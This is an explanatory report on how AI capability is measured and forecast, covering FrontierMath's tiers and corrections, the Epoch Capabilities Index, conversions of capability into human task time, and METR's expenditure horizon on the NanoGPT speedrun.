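A program checks the answers. The model can reason at length and run Python code, within a limit of one million tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write). It then submits a short Python function that returns the answer, often a whole number or a symbolic expression. The answers are large or complicated, so the chance of guessing one correctly is below 1%. Scores can therefore fall close to zero, unlike on multiple-choice tests, where guessing alone earns some points.

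The program checks only the final answer, so a nearly complete solution gets no credit. Naskręcki, a mathematician who wrote problems for Tier 4, analysed 11 attempts at one of his, which requires seven conceptual steps. Only one attempt reached the right answer, although together the 11 covered most of the solution. If the seven steps were independent, a model with a 71% chance of success on each would solve the problem 9% of the time. At 91% per step, it would solve it 52% of the time. Steady improvement on individual steps can therefore look like a sudden jump in the score.

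Epoch AI has published 12 problems as examples and keeps the others private, though OpenAI, which funded the benchmark, has access to most of them. *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that OpenAI had all 290 private problems in Tiers 1–3 and the solutions to 237 of them, as well as 28 of the 48 private Tier 4 problems with their solutions. Epoch AI withheld the rest, which makes it possible to check whether this access inflates OpenAI's scores. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of the Tier 4 problems that OpenAI had and 55% of those OpenAI did not have, the opposite of what inflation would produce. On Tiers 1–3, it solved 52% of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42% of the others. Epoch AI considered neither difference statistically significant.

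### From 6% to saturation in 14 months

At launch, most leading models scored zero on Tier 4. The best, OpenAI's o4-mini, scored 6.3% (Wolf, 2025, *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics*), which is three of the 48 private problems. The record reached 48% in May 2026. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected version of the tier. That month, the Chinese outlet QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* that Astra had since solved the last problem no AI had solved, and that Epoch AI had declared the tier saturated.

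Between the last two scores, on June 12, 2026, Epoch AI released a new version of FrontierMath after finding errors in 42% of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 123 corrected and five removed problems in Tiers 1–3, and 12 corrected and seven removed in Tier 4. The removals left 43 problems in Tier 4, two of them public.

Expert review had missed most of these errors. In 2024 a second review of a random sample found errors in about one problem in 20, which Besiroglu and colleagues compared to the error rates of other major benchmarks. In May 2026 an AI-assisted review flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and the count was higher after human review. Few people can check a problem that takes a specialist days to solve, so such errors are probably harder to find in the upper tiers of any expert set.

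The scores from May and September are not strictly comparable, because faulty problems lower the highest achievable score. The 19 faulty Tier 4 problems made up 38% of the original 50. If no model could get credit for any of them, the maximum score was 62%, and a model at 48% had solved about three quarters of the valid problems. With that maximum, the rise from May to September is 2.5 units of log-odds, compared with 3.8 units if the maximum was 100% throughout. The true figure may lie between the two, since models could still pass some of the faulty problems.

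Epoch AI had also changed the test before June. The changelog in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that Epoch AI raised the token budget tenfold in November 2025 and then reran only a selection of recent, high-performing models. In January 2026 it fixed two more Tier 4 problems. One had a faulty grader, and correcting it gave five GPT-5-series configurations a point each, although they hadn't solved anything new.

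### Sampling error in small expert sets

Expert problems are expensive, so the top tiers are small. In a tier of 43 problems, each one is worth 2.3 percentage points. At a pass rate of 50%, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 43), or 7.6 points, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 15 points either way. Reducing the standard error to 2 points would take 625 problems.

Only the 41 private problems count towards the published scores, which makes the error slightly larger. The scores in OpenAI's table correspond to the following numbers of problems.

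| Model | Score | Problems solved, of 41 | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 97.6% | 40 | 2.4 points |
| Claude Fable 5 | 87.8% | 36 | 5.1 points |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.0% | 34 | 5.9 points |
| Claude Opus 5 | 73.2% | 30 | 6.9 points |

Astra solved four more problems than Fable 5. Both models took the same test, so only the problems that one solved and the other didn't are evidence of which is better. Suppose Astra solved everything that Fable 5 solved, plus four more. If the two models were equally good, all four differences would still favour the same model one time in eight. The result is therefore weak evidence that Astra is better, and weaker evidence of how much better. OpenAI also reports each model's best score across its effort settings, which favours models with more settings.

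Results also vary between runs of the same model. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* describes two runs in which GPT-5 Pro solved six of the 48 problems. It solved only four problems both times, so it solved eight in total. Averaging over more runs reduces this variation, but not the error from having only a few dozen problems.

### What a tier says about difficulty for models

Tiers are useful for forecasting only if problems that experts find harder are also harder for models. School mathematics competitions provide good evidence that they are. Epoch AI combined two sets of human difficulty ratings into one scale and compared it with models' results on 2025 competitions. Publicly available models solved more than 95% of the problems rated up to 5. GPT-5 solved 69% at level 6. Some unreleased models solved the problems they attempted at levels 7 and 8, but no model solved either problem at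 level 9. The order is clear, though the upper levels had two to five problems each.

FrontierMath's tiers show the same order of difficulty but are closer together. On the old version, Gemini 3 Pro scored 38% on Tiers 1–3 and 19% on Tier 4, while GPT-5.4 Pro scored 50% and 38%. In log-odds, Tier 4 was 1.0 units harder for the first model and 0.5 units harder for the second. Each gap has a standard error of 0.3 to 0.4 units, so the two gaps could be equal. Either way, Tier 4 was only a little harder than the average of Tiers 1–3, and the difference was much smaller than the four units in the example above.

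The tier labels rank problems by difficulty but don't show whether the step from Tier 2 to Tier 3 is larger than the step from Tier 3 to Tier 4. A rise from 40% to 60% on one tier doesn't correspond to a fixed rise on another. Each tier produces a pass rate with its own ceiling, so the designer has several short scales and needs a statistical model to connect them.

Problems within a tier may not be equally difficult. In 2025, Epoch AI gave 23 FrontierMath problems to eight teams of strong mathematics students and subject experts, who had four and a half hours and internet access. The average team solved 19% and o4-mini solved 22%. Research-level problems made up 70% of this test but 40% of the full benchmark, so Epoch AI reweighted the results by tier. If problems within a tier were interchangeable, o4-mini's reweighted score should have matched its score on the full benchmark. The reweighted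 score was 37%, while the measured score was 19%.

Epoch AI suggests that the Tier 1 and Tier 2 problems in the competition were easier than usual for their tiers. This is plausible because the organisers had chosen problems that needed less background knowledge. But chance could also explain much of the gap, since the test contained only three Tier 2 problems and each was worth 13 points after reweighting.

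The evaluation set-up can also weaken the link between a problem's tier and whether a model solves it. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results* compares two evaluations of OpenAI's o3-mini. Epoch AI measured a score of 11% and found that the model did much better on Tier 1 than on Tiers 2 and 3. OpenAI reported 32% overall and almost as high a score on Tier 3 alone. OpenAI may have used a stronger harness or more computation, and it tested a different selection of problems.

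Tools change which problems are hard. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* counts 14 problems that only ChatGPT Agent had solved, over 16 runs. It was the only system in the comparison with web search, which helps when a solution adapts a result from the literature. Epoch AI's *AI in math* records that, as of October 2025, 57% of the problems had been solved at least once by some model. The 2026 correction then found errors in 43% of the problems in Tiers 1–3, so errors in the answer key probably explain some of the problems that models seemed unable to solve.

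### Tiers as forecast questions

Forecasters can also predict scores on a hard tier. For the Hard tier of LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of competitive programming problems, the median expert forecast for 2026 was 14%. GPT-5.2 solved five of the 15 problems (33%) in one set.

With 15 problems, the standard error of that result is 12 points. If the model's true pass rate were 14%, it would still solve five or more about one time in 20. The result suggests that the experts' expectations were too low, but with a single set of this size, luck could be part of the explanation. A forecast question about such a tier should name the set of problems and the number of attempts, because the highest of several noisy scores tends to exceed the true pass rate.

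In a similar question on the prediction market Manifold, *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score*, traders gave a 57% chance to a best score between 60% and 80% by the end of 2026, and only 4% to a score of 90% or more. Under the rules, an updated version of the tier counts if its difficulty is comparable. After the June correction, that rule mattered as much as any judgement about AI progress, because scores above 90% may have been impossible on the old version.

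### Unsolved problems as the top tier

Designers who run out of problems that experts can solve can use problems that nobody has solved. On September 1, 2026, Epoch AI released FrontierMath Erdős, which draws on questions that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or popularised and that Thomas Bloom catalogues on a public website. From the 652 problems still open, Bloom chose 68 conjectures that seemed most interesting and difficult (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026, *FrontierMath Erdős*). A solution to any of them had to be worth a paper in a high-level journal.

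Open problems have no answer key, so the model must write its proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. The model gets one attempt to prove the conjecture and one to disprove it, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time, and no internet access.

GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems (3%), while GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Astra solved three more in further attempts with larger budgets and varying set-ups. The benchmark run cost roughly $20,000, and the total including the further attempts was over $220,000.

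This design leaves models a lot of room to improve, and a model trained before August 2026 cannot have memorised a solution. Each success also matters outside the test because it is a new piece of mathematics. Adamczewski and Bloom estimate that each solution costs about $10,000, assuming a 3% success rate and $300 per attempt.

The results are a much less regular series to extrapolate. Four of the five models scored zero, so we can't rank those four or see a trend. A model that scores zero out of 68 could still have a true success rate of up to about 4%, and the 95% confidence interval for Astra's rate runs from 0.4% to 10%. Even the difference between Astra and the others is therefore uncertain from the benchmark run alone.

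Repeated attempts show that difficulty varies widely between problems. Astra solved problem 74 in all six attempts and problem 126 in all four, but 172 attempts at 56 other conjectures produced no solutions. The score will rise when a model becomes capable enough to solve particular problems, and nobody knows how capable it must be for each one. Some problems may also be linked. Seven concern Sidon sets, which are collections of numbers whose pairwise sums are all different, and Bloom thinks it possible that a single insight could settle all seven, though he would find it surprising.

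The score also depends on things other than mathematical ability. Translating a proof into Lean can take far more work than finding it. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) cites an 18-page AI proof on another Erdős problem whose Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines. The model's price matters too. Astra disproved a third conjecture in the benchmark run, but the result didn't count because it cost $405. If the model's price had been 26% lower, the same work would have raised the score from two problems to three.

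Epoch AI's other set of unsolved problems, FrontierMath: Open Problems, uses tiers to rank mathematical significance rather than difficulty. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* (2026), an editorial board of mathematicians helped to judge that significance. The tiers indicate how much a solution would matter, but not how soon to expect one. Adamczewski and Bloom note that 10–40% of those problems may have no solution of the required kind, so the highest achievable score is unknown. FrontierMath Erdős mostly avoids this problem by accepting disproofs, although some conjectures could be impossible to prove or disprove in Lean.

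By October 29, 2026, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from OpenAI's release of more than 700 proofs that month. These solutions don't change any model's benchmark score, because they didn't follow the fixed budget and set-up. But they can enter the training data of later models. Epoch AI's remedy is to leave out the problems solved before a model's training data ends and compare all models on the rest. That would currently leave 51 problems, none of which AI has solved, so a new model would probably score lower on them than an equally able model would have scored on the original 68.

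## Joining many benchmarks into one scale

Forecasters can build a long trend from benchmarks that each cover a short range of capability by placing them all on one scale. This technique, called stitching, relies on models tested on several of the benchmarks. If a model scores well on an old benchmark and badly on a new one, the difference shows how much harder the new one is. Evaluators can then compare a model tested only on the old benchmark with one tested only on the new one.

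Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, stitched together results for 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The researchers work at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, and their method is the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI updates as new results appear. The method predicts the score of model m on benchmark b with this formula:

score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b))

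This is the two-parameter curve of item response theory, applied to whole benchmarks instead of single questions. C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). The slope α_b is low for benchmarks whose tasks differ widely in difficulty.

### Comparing models that share no benchmark

Suppose that all slopes are 1 and that model Z scores 73% on benchmark A and 27% on benchmark B. These scores are log-odds of +1 and −1. Z's ability is therefore one unit above A's difficulty and one unit below B's, so B is two units harder than A.

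Model X took only A and scored 88%, which puts it two units above A. Model Y took only B and scored 73%, which puts it one unit above B and three units above A. Y is therefore one unit more capable than X, although its raw score is lower. The formula also estimates each model's score on the benchmark it didn't take.

| Model | Capability | Score on A (difficulty 0) | Score on B (difficulty 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
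| Z | 1 | 73% | 27% |
| X | 2 | 88% | 50% (predicted) |
| Y | 3 | 95% (predicted) | 73% |

Without Z, the comparison would be impossible, because the scores of X and Y would fit whether B were two units harder than A or ten units easier. If the slopes are also unknown, a single shared model isn't enough, because a new benchmark has two unknowns, its difficulty and its slope.

Testing more models on both benchmarks also makes the link more precise. If A and B have 100 questions each, chance error in Z's two scores gives the two-unit gap a standard error of 0.32 units. With ten models like Z, the error would fall to 0.10. A chain of several benchmarks usually connects the oldest models to the newest, and each link adds error. Five independent links with an error of 0.32 each have a combined error of 0.71.

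More questions can't correct for a shared model's unusual mix of skills. If benchmark B tests programming and the shared model, Z, is exceptionally good at it, B will look easier than it is, and the estimate of Y's capability will be too low.

### Fitting the scale

The dataset of Ho and colleagues has scores for 1,324 of the 6,802 possible combinations of model and benchmark, or about a fifth. To ensure enough overlap, they left out models with scores on three or fewer benchmarks. A program takes a few seconds to estimate the capabilities, difficulties and slopes. It starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1, then adjusts them to minimise the sum of the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, plus a penalty that discourages extreme values.

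The scores alone don't determine a unique set of capabilities, difficulties and slopes. Adding 5 to every capability and every difficulty changes no prediction, because the formula uses only the difference between them. Doubling all capabilities and difficulties while halving all slopes also changes no prediction. Ho and colleagues therefore fixed the zero point and the unit by convention, setting the difficulty of WinoGrande, an older test of common-sense reasoning, to 0 and its slope to 1. A model with a capability of 0 is then expected to score 50% on WinoGrande, and a model with a capability of 1 is expected to score 73%. On this scale, GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

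The method doesn't require timing people on the tasks. It also doesn't use release dates or training compute, which helps forecasters because any trend over time is then a finding, not an assumption. The capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67).

Leaving out compute also let Ho and colleagues study how capability relates to compute without circular reasoning. They estimated that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of about six each year, but this figure is very uncertain. Estimates across three families of Meta's LLaMA models ranged from no reduction to a factor of 50.

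One number per model predicts that model's benchmark scores fairly well. The average R² (the share of the variation in scores that the formula accounts for) was 0.81 on benchmarks with more than 40 scores and 0.71 on all benchmarks with more than 25.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

The ECI combines 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. To get convenient numbers, Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, to 130 and GPT-5 to 150. These two fixed points define a linear scale, as the freezing and boiling points of water do for Celsius. Ho and colleagues put the two models 0.84 units apart, so one of their units equals about 24 index points. The conversion is approximate because the data and fitting method have since changed.

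Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes the current method, which is Bayesian and produces a range of plausible values for each model instead of a single best value. Epoch AI publishes the mean and a 90% interval. The method also estimates how noisy each benchmark is. If scores have a standard deviation of s around an expected score of 50%, their standard deviation around any other expected score p is 2s√(p(1 − p)). With s at 10 percentage points, the standard deviation is 6 points at an expected score of 90% and 2 points at 99%.

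Scores near the maximum still give less information about capability, because the curve is so flat there. A model's value therefore depends mostly on the benchmarks where it scores neither very high nor very low.

A benchmark's slope also shows how long it will remain useful. Epoch AI compares WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, with the first ARC-AGI benchmark. Both have a difficulty of 145.4, but WeirdML's slope is 0.08 and ARC-AGI's is 0.21. A model needs about 35 more index points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI. If the best models gain 14 points a year, they cross that range in two and a half years on WeirdML and in about 11 months on ARC-AGI. During those 11 months, ARC-AGI separates models of similar capability better than WeirdML does.

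The following values come from the table that Epoch AI published in early September 2026.

| Model | Release | ECI | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8 to 130.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130 | fixed |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 140.9 to 143.7 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | fixed |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 153.1 | 151.3 to 155.1 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | March 2026 | 158.6 | 156.1 to 161.2 |
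| Claude Fable 5 | June 2026 | 162.5 | 159.3 to 165.8 |

Later that month, Epoch AI gave GPT-6 Astra a score of 167. Scores have therefore risen about 41 points in the three and a half years from GPT-4 to Astra. The first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, appeared in September 2024. Since then, the highest score has risen roughly linearly at 14 points a year.

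The intervals describe each model's position relative to the two fixed models, so those two have no interval. GPT-5.1, which is very close to GPT-5, has an interval only 2.3 points wide, while GPT-4's is 9.3 points wide. The interval for StableLM-Tuned-Alpha-7B, a small 2023 model that scored 54, is 39 points wide.

Small leads at the top of the scale are weak evidence that one model is more capable than another. Fable 5 scored 0.8 points higher than GPT-5.5 Pro, or about three weeks of progress at 14 points a year. But Fable 5's interval is 6.4 points wide, or more than five months. Some of the error probably affects both models in the same way, so their order is somewhat more certain than the separate intervals suggest.

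### What the points mean

Epoch AI says absolute ECI values are meaningless by themselves. Only differences between models' scores are meaningful, and they have no unit outside the index. Epoch AI intends the scale to be linear, so that a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive as one from 140 to 150, but the scores alone can't confirm this.

One remedy is to compare gaps on the scale with gaps between familiar models. On Ho and colleagues' scale, o1-mini is ahead of GPT-4 by about half the distance between GPT-4 and GPT-5. That helps people who have used all three models. But as Ho and colleagues acknowledge, knowing that a future system will be two such jumps ahead of today's best doesn't tell them which tasks it will be able to do.

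Forecasters can also convert the index back into benchmark scores. A model with an index value of 150 has an expected score of 72% on ARC-AGI and 59% on WeirdML. A forecast of the index therefore gives a forecast for every benchmark in it, although these forecasts will be poor for models with an unusual mix of skills.

### Revisions to past values

Epoch AI fits all the models and benchmarks together, so new results can change the scores of old models. In June 2026, ProPakistani reported scores of 161 for Fable 5 and 160 for GPT-5.5 Pro, while Epoch AI's September table lists 162.5 and 161.7. Both scores rose by about a point and a half, which is more than a month of progress at the recent pace. New test results, a refit or a change of method could explain the rise. The gap between the two models barely changed, so differences between models in one edition of the table are a safer basis for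 a forecast than scores taken from two editions.

The fixed points can also stretch the rest of the scale. Suppose new data reduce the estimated difference in capability between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 by 10%. The two models stay 20 points apart on the index, so each point now stands for 10% less capability. A model that was 12 points above GPT-5 moves to 13.3 points above it, even if its estimated lead in capability has not changed. Epoch AI has said that it may also choose new fixed points in the future.

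### What counts as general capability

The benchmarks in the index determine what it measures. Epoch AI looks for benchmarks that are diverse, economically valuable, unsaturated and widely used. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that their selection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning and covers only part of economically useful work. A highly specialised model can score low even if it excels in its own field.

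Because the method uses one average score per benchmark, the index also depends on how designers divide up their tests. If they split a benchmark into two similar halves and published them separately, its questions would have about twice as much influence on the index, even though the questions and answers were the same. Fitting the model to individual questions would avoid this, but many developers don't publish results for each question.

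Capability also isn't a single quantity. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a programming benchmark, and that several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, which uses images. Google's Gemini models tended to show the reverse pattern. In a related analysis, Greg Burnham of Epoch AI found that two components explain most of the variation in benchmark scores. The first is close to general capability. Burnham named the second "Claudiness", a profile of strong programming and weak vision and mathematics. If developers move towards that profile, a forecast of the index may be correct while forecasts of programming scores are too low and forecasts of vision scores are too high.

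To capture some of these differences, Epoch AI publishes separate indices for mathematics, software engineering and cybersecurity. A model that scores 160 in mathematics and 155 overall does as well on mathematics benchmarks as Epoch AI would expect from a model that scores 160 overall. But Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* warns that these indices can't show long-term trends within a field, because they take the benchmark difficulties and slopes from the general index. If models improved unusually fast at mathematics, the general fit could hide part of that improvement by assigning lower difficulties to new mathematics benchmarks.

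Other organisations can choose benchmarks for their own purposes, and Anthropic, for example, has its own index. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR found progress on this index has been 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it was before. METR cautioned that the index measures performance on tasks that are easy to check and may overstate the real improvement.

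### Scores from different test settings

The ECI includes scores from Epoch AI's own tests, independent leaderboards and developers' reports. Epoch AI tests all models with the same set-up, but the other sources may use different prompts, harnesses or amounts of computation. These differences can change scores greatly. On ARC-AGI-3, a change of harness raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 7.8% to 38.3%. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.21, the same rise would add more than 9 index points to the implied capability. Averaging over many benchmarks reduces the effect on the index, unless the developer uses a more favourable set-up in all of its reports.

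Developers may also publish only their best results. Epoch AI limits this bias by including its own tests and independent leaderboards, which report scores whatever the outcome. That doesn't help when a developer has trained a model to do well on particular benchmarks. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, do this more aggressively. The index may therefore understate how far these models are behind closed ones.

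### The ends of the range

The ECI has no theoretical maximum, but it can measure only as far as the hardest benchmarks allow. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.21, an increase from 98% to 99% corresponds to 3.4 index points, or almost three months of progress. Epoch AI lists a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%, after adjusting for each benchmark's minimum and maximum. A new model that nearly saturates all but three of its benchmarks therefore gets no ECI value until someone tests it on harder ones.

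New benchmarks cause the opposite problem, because most models score close to zero on them. Ho and colleagues think their difficulty estimates for the hardest benchmarks are somewhat too high for this reason. Correcting a benchmark's difficulty later also changes the estimated capability of the models tested on it.

Epoch AI's published record starts in February 2023, while METR's time horizons go back to GPT-2. A reader commenting on *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* called the exclusion of earlier models a mistake, arguing that extending the index backwards with older, now saturated benchmarks would show whether the method can adapt when today's benchmarks saturate too. The reader conceded that data on older models may be harder to collect. The record since 2023 includes only a few generations of benchmarks, so it offers limited evidence on how well the scale works when benchmarks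 are replaced.

### Converting capability into human time

Ho and colleagues tried to give their scale an outside unit by relating it to METR's time horizons. They used about 60% of the models that had both measures to fit a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon, then tested it on the remaining 40%. The line had an R² of 0.85:

time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

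Each unit of capability multiplies the time horizon by 40, so the horizon doubles every 0.19 units, or about 4.5 index points. This is close to the 5 points per doubling that Epoch AI observed when it launched the ECI. Kwa and colleagues published measured horizons for several models on the list, so we can compare the formula's results with theirs.

| Model | Capability | Horizon from the formula | Horizon measured by METR |
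|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 1.67 | 4.9 minutes | 6.4 minutes |
| o1 | 2.28 | 46 minutes | 39 minutes |
| o3 | 2.51 | 108 minutes | about 110 minutes |

The agreement is good, but this isn't an independent test, since some of these models may have been used to fit the line.

The stitched scale also predicted time horizons better than most single benchmarks did. Twenty of the 38 benchmarks had too little data for the comparison, and the median R² among the other 18 was 0.62. GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, had an R² of 0.75. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but only about ten models had both a FrontierMath score and a time horizon, and a high correlation is easy to get with so few models.

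The exponential in the formula turns small errors in capability into large errors in the time horizon. For GPT-5, a capability of 2.6 gives a horizon of about 150 minutes, while the more exact 2.65 gives 181 minutes. The errors matter more for newer models. Converting Fable 5's ECI score to the paper's units gives a horizon of about 21 hours, and the ends of its 90% interval give 13 and 35 hours. This range doesn't include the uncertainty in the line, which Ho and colleagues fitted to much weaker models. The upper part of the range is also hard to check, because METR's original suite had no tasks longer than 30 hours and few close to that length.

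Even an accurate conversion would only give a horizon for tasks like METR's. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* cites data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally to argue that horizons extrapolated from ECI scores greatly overestimate the length of real research tasks that AI can do.

#### Anchoring individual tasks

In *BRIDGE*, Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026) relate human time to the difficulty of individual tasks rather than to the capability of models. They combined METR's 170 tasks with tasks from four other benchmarks: SWE-bench Verified, MLE-bench (machine-learning competitions), GDPval (professional work from 44 occupations) and Cybench (cybersecurity challenges). They then estimated each model's ability and each task's difficulty and slope from a record of which models solved which tasks. The record covered 51% of the possible model-task pairs.

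METR's tasks come with human times, so Liu and colleagues could fit a straight line between difficulty and the logarithm of time:

log(human time) = slope × difficulty + intercept

The R² was 0.81, and each additional unit of difficulty multiplied the human time by 2.26. The line gives estimated times for tasks that nobody has been timed on. If a METR task on the line takes people 30 minutes, the estimated time for a new task three units harder is 30 × 2.26³ minutes, or almost six hours.

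The same line converts a model's ability into a time horizon. A model has a 50% chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals the model's ability, so its 50% horizon is the time a human needs for a task of that difficulty. Liu and colleagues did this for the best model in each two-month period and found that the horizon doubled about every six months, compared with about seven in METR's original estimate.

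This result and METR's trend share much of their evidence, although Liu and colleagues describe the result as independent validation of the trend. The line depends on METR's tasks and human times, so errors in those times carry over to every benchmark BRIDGE converts. Kwa and colleagues had already found a similarly close link between human time and models' success rates on the same tasks.

Estimates for single tasks can be inaccurate even when R² is high, because METR's tasks range from one second to 30 hours. If human times typically differ from the average by a factor of 20, estimates with an R² of 0.81 are still typically off by a factor of 3.7. A task estimated at two hours could easily take a human half an hour or seven hours.

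The other benchmarks provide a better test because BRIDGE doesn't use their human times to fit the line. Liu and colleagues report that the estimates for SWE-bench Verified and Cybench agree well with the available human data. For SWE-bench Verified, those data are the annotators' estimates, which proved too low when METR had contractors try some of the short problems. Agreement with these estimates is weaker evidence than agreement with measured times.

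Some of the data also fit the statistical model poorly. Liu and colleagues count each MLE-bench competition as three tasks: submitting a valid entry, beating the median score and winning a medal. Among models of equal ability, those that succeed on one of these tasks are more likely to succeed on another, which violates the independence assumption of item response theory. Gemini 3 Pro, a language model, decided whether each GDPval answer was a success, so its errors affect the difficulty estimates.

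BRIDGE means evaluators don't have to time people on every new benchmark, but it needs tasks that some models solve and others don't. Liu and colleagues left out the Cybench tasks that no model had solved because their difficulty estimates would be unreliable. Evaluators still have to time people on tasks that no current model can solve.

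## Using quantities with no built-in maximum

Some measures of capability, such as money spent, running time and prediction error, are continuous rather than based on tasks that a model passes or fails. Evaluators can report them without fitting a curve to pass rates. These measures don't stop at a score of 100%, but they still have limits, because a program can't run in zero time and no model can predict text perfectly.

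### The expenditure horizon

An agent's expenditure horizon is the budget at which it achieves the same improvement as a person who spends the same amount. METR (2026) introduced the metric in July for optimisation problems, where the aim is to improve a number such as a program's running time. The person becomes better value than the agent once spending exceeds the horizon.

To find the horizon, an evaluator needs two curves of improvement against money spent, one for the agent and one for people. Agents currently do better on small budgets, but their returns diminish faster. For example, a person might gain 1% for every $2,500, while an agent's gain grows with the square root of its budget.

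| Budget | Person's gain | Agent's gain |
|---|---|---|
| $100 | 0.04% | 0.2% |
| $625 | 0.25% | 0.5% |
| $2,500 | 1% | 1% |
| $10,000 | 4% | 2% |

The curves cross at $2,500, which is the expenditure horizon. A buyer would save the most by stopping the agent sooner, at $625. By then it has gained 0.5%, which would have cost $1,250 in human labour, so the saving is $625. METR thinks this maximum saving reflects an agent's economic value somewhat better than the horizon does, but finds the horizon easier to describe and estimate.

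METR tried the method on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. The model must reach a fixed level of accuracy in predicting web text, and it must be trained on eight H100 graphics processors. Between May 2024 and April 2026, contestants cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes over 82 records.

For the human curve, METR asked two prolific contributors about six of their records, which had taken about 142 hours in total and produced a combined speed-up of 9.8%, or roughly 14 hours per 1%. Claude Opus 4.6 also estimated how many hours each record took from its code and the discussion around it, which gave 10 hours per 1%. Its estimates for the six known records were too low, so METR multiplied all its estimates by 1.58. This gave about 16 hours per 1%, or $2,400 at $150 an hour, which METR rounded to $2,500.

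Six models then worked alone from record 78, which trains in 85.56 seconds. Each could spend up to $10,000 over five days, and in most cases 70–90% of the money went on experiments. Training times vary by chance, so METR reran the solutions to see which gains were real. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real progress, so their horizons were zero. The other four had horizons from $600 to $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 ranked highest, with a speed-up of about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5 reached $2,300 with about 1%.

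These sums are small compared with the $250,000 of human labour that METR estimates has gone into the speedrun. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* notes that the test didn't include Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Claude Opus 5, which could do better. The test also measured only agents working alone, while researchers usually work with agents.

#### How much the human estimate matters

METR recalculated the horizons with a lower and a higher human cost. The agent and the person have gained the same amount at the crossing point, so dividing the horizon by the assumed human cost of a 1% gain gives the agent's gain at that point.

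| Human cost of 1% | Opus 4.8: horizon | Opus 4.8: gain | GPT-5.5: horizon | GPT-5.5: gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | 0.12% | $160 | 0.16% |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | 1.32% | $2,300 | 0.92% |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | 1.44% | $9,400 | 0.94% |

A tenfold change in the human cost changes Opus 4.8's horizon by a factor of 120, and at the lowest cost the ranking of the two models reverses. The gains vary less with the human cost once the agents have levelled off. Raising the cost from $2,500 to $10,000 more than quadruples Opus 4.8's horizon, but the gain at the crossing point rises only from 1.32% to 1.44%.

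The human cost is probably higher than $2,500. METR's estimate leaves out about 500 hours that one contributor reported spending on background thinking and discussion over the year. That is about 28 hours for each of his 18 records, more than the average of 24 hours that the two contributors reported working on each record. The estimate also leaves out the work of researchers whose published ideas the contributors borrowed.

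The agents' gains are uncertain too. The speedrun's maintainer reviewed their changes, and the ones he would have accepted produced roughly 60% of Opus 4.8's speed-up and 50% of GPT-5.5's. He rejected some as brittle, such as freezing part of the network just before it reached the target.

#### What happens as agents improve

The horizon can grow much faster than the agent's ability. If the agent in the first example gained twice as much at every budget, its horizon would rise from $2,500 to $10,000. More generally, if the agent's gain is proportional to its budget raised to the power r, doubling the gain at every budget multiplies the horizon by 2^(1/(1 − r)). The factor is 4 when r is 0.5, 32 when r is 0.8 and 1,024 when r is 0.9. Small improvements therefore produce very large increases in the horizon as agents' returns come to resemble people's.

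Once agents outperform people at every budget, the curves no longer cross and the horizon has no finite value. In a review of capability metrics, METR (2026) describes an alternative, which is to compare what people and agents cost to reach the same score. If a person needs $2,500 for a gain that costs an agent $50, the ratio is 50. A forecaster could extend a trend in this ratio past the point where agents overtake people, which isn't possible with the horizon.

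Keeping a series comparable is also difficult. When METR started some earlier runs from record 12, the models already knew some of the improvements contestants made later. A more recent starting point avoids this, but it may include work by other agents, as record 78 did, which leaves fewer easy gains. Moving the starting point for each generation of models also changes the test.

### Speed-up on a fixed task

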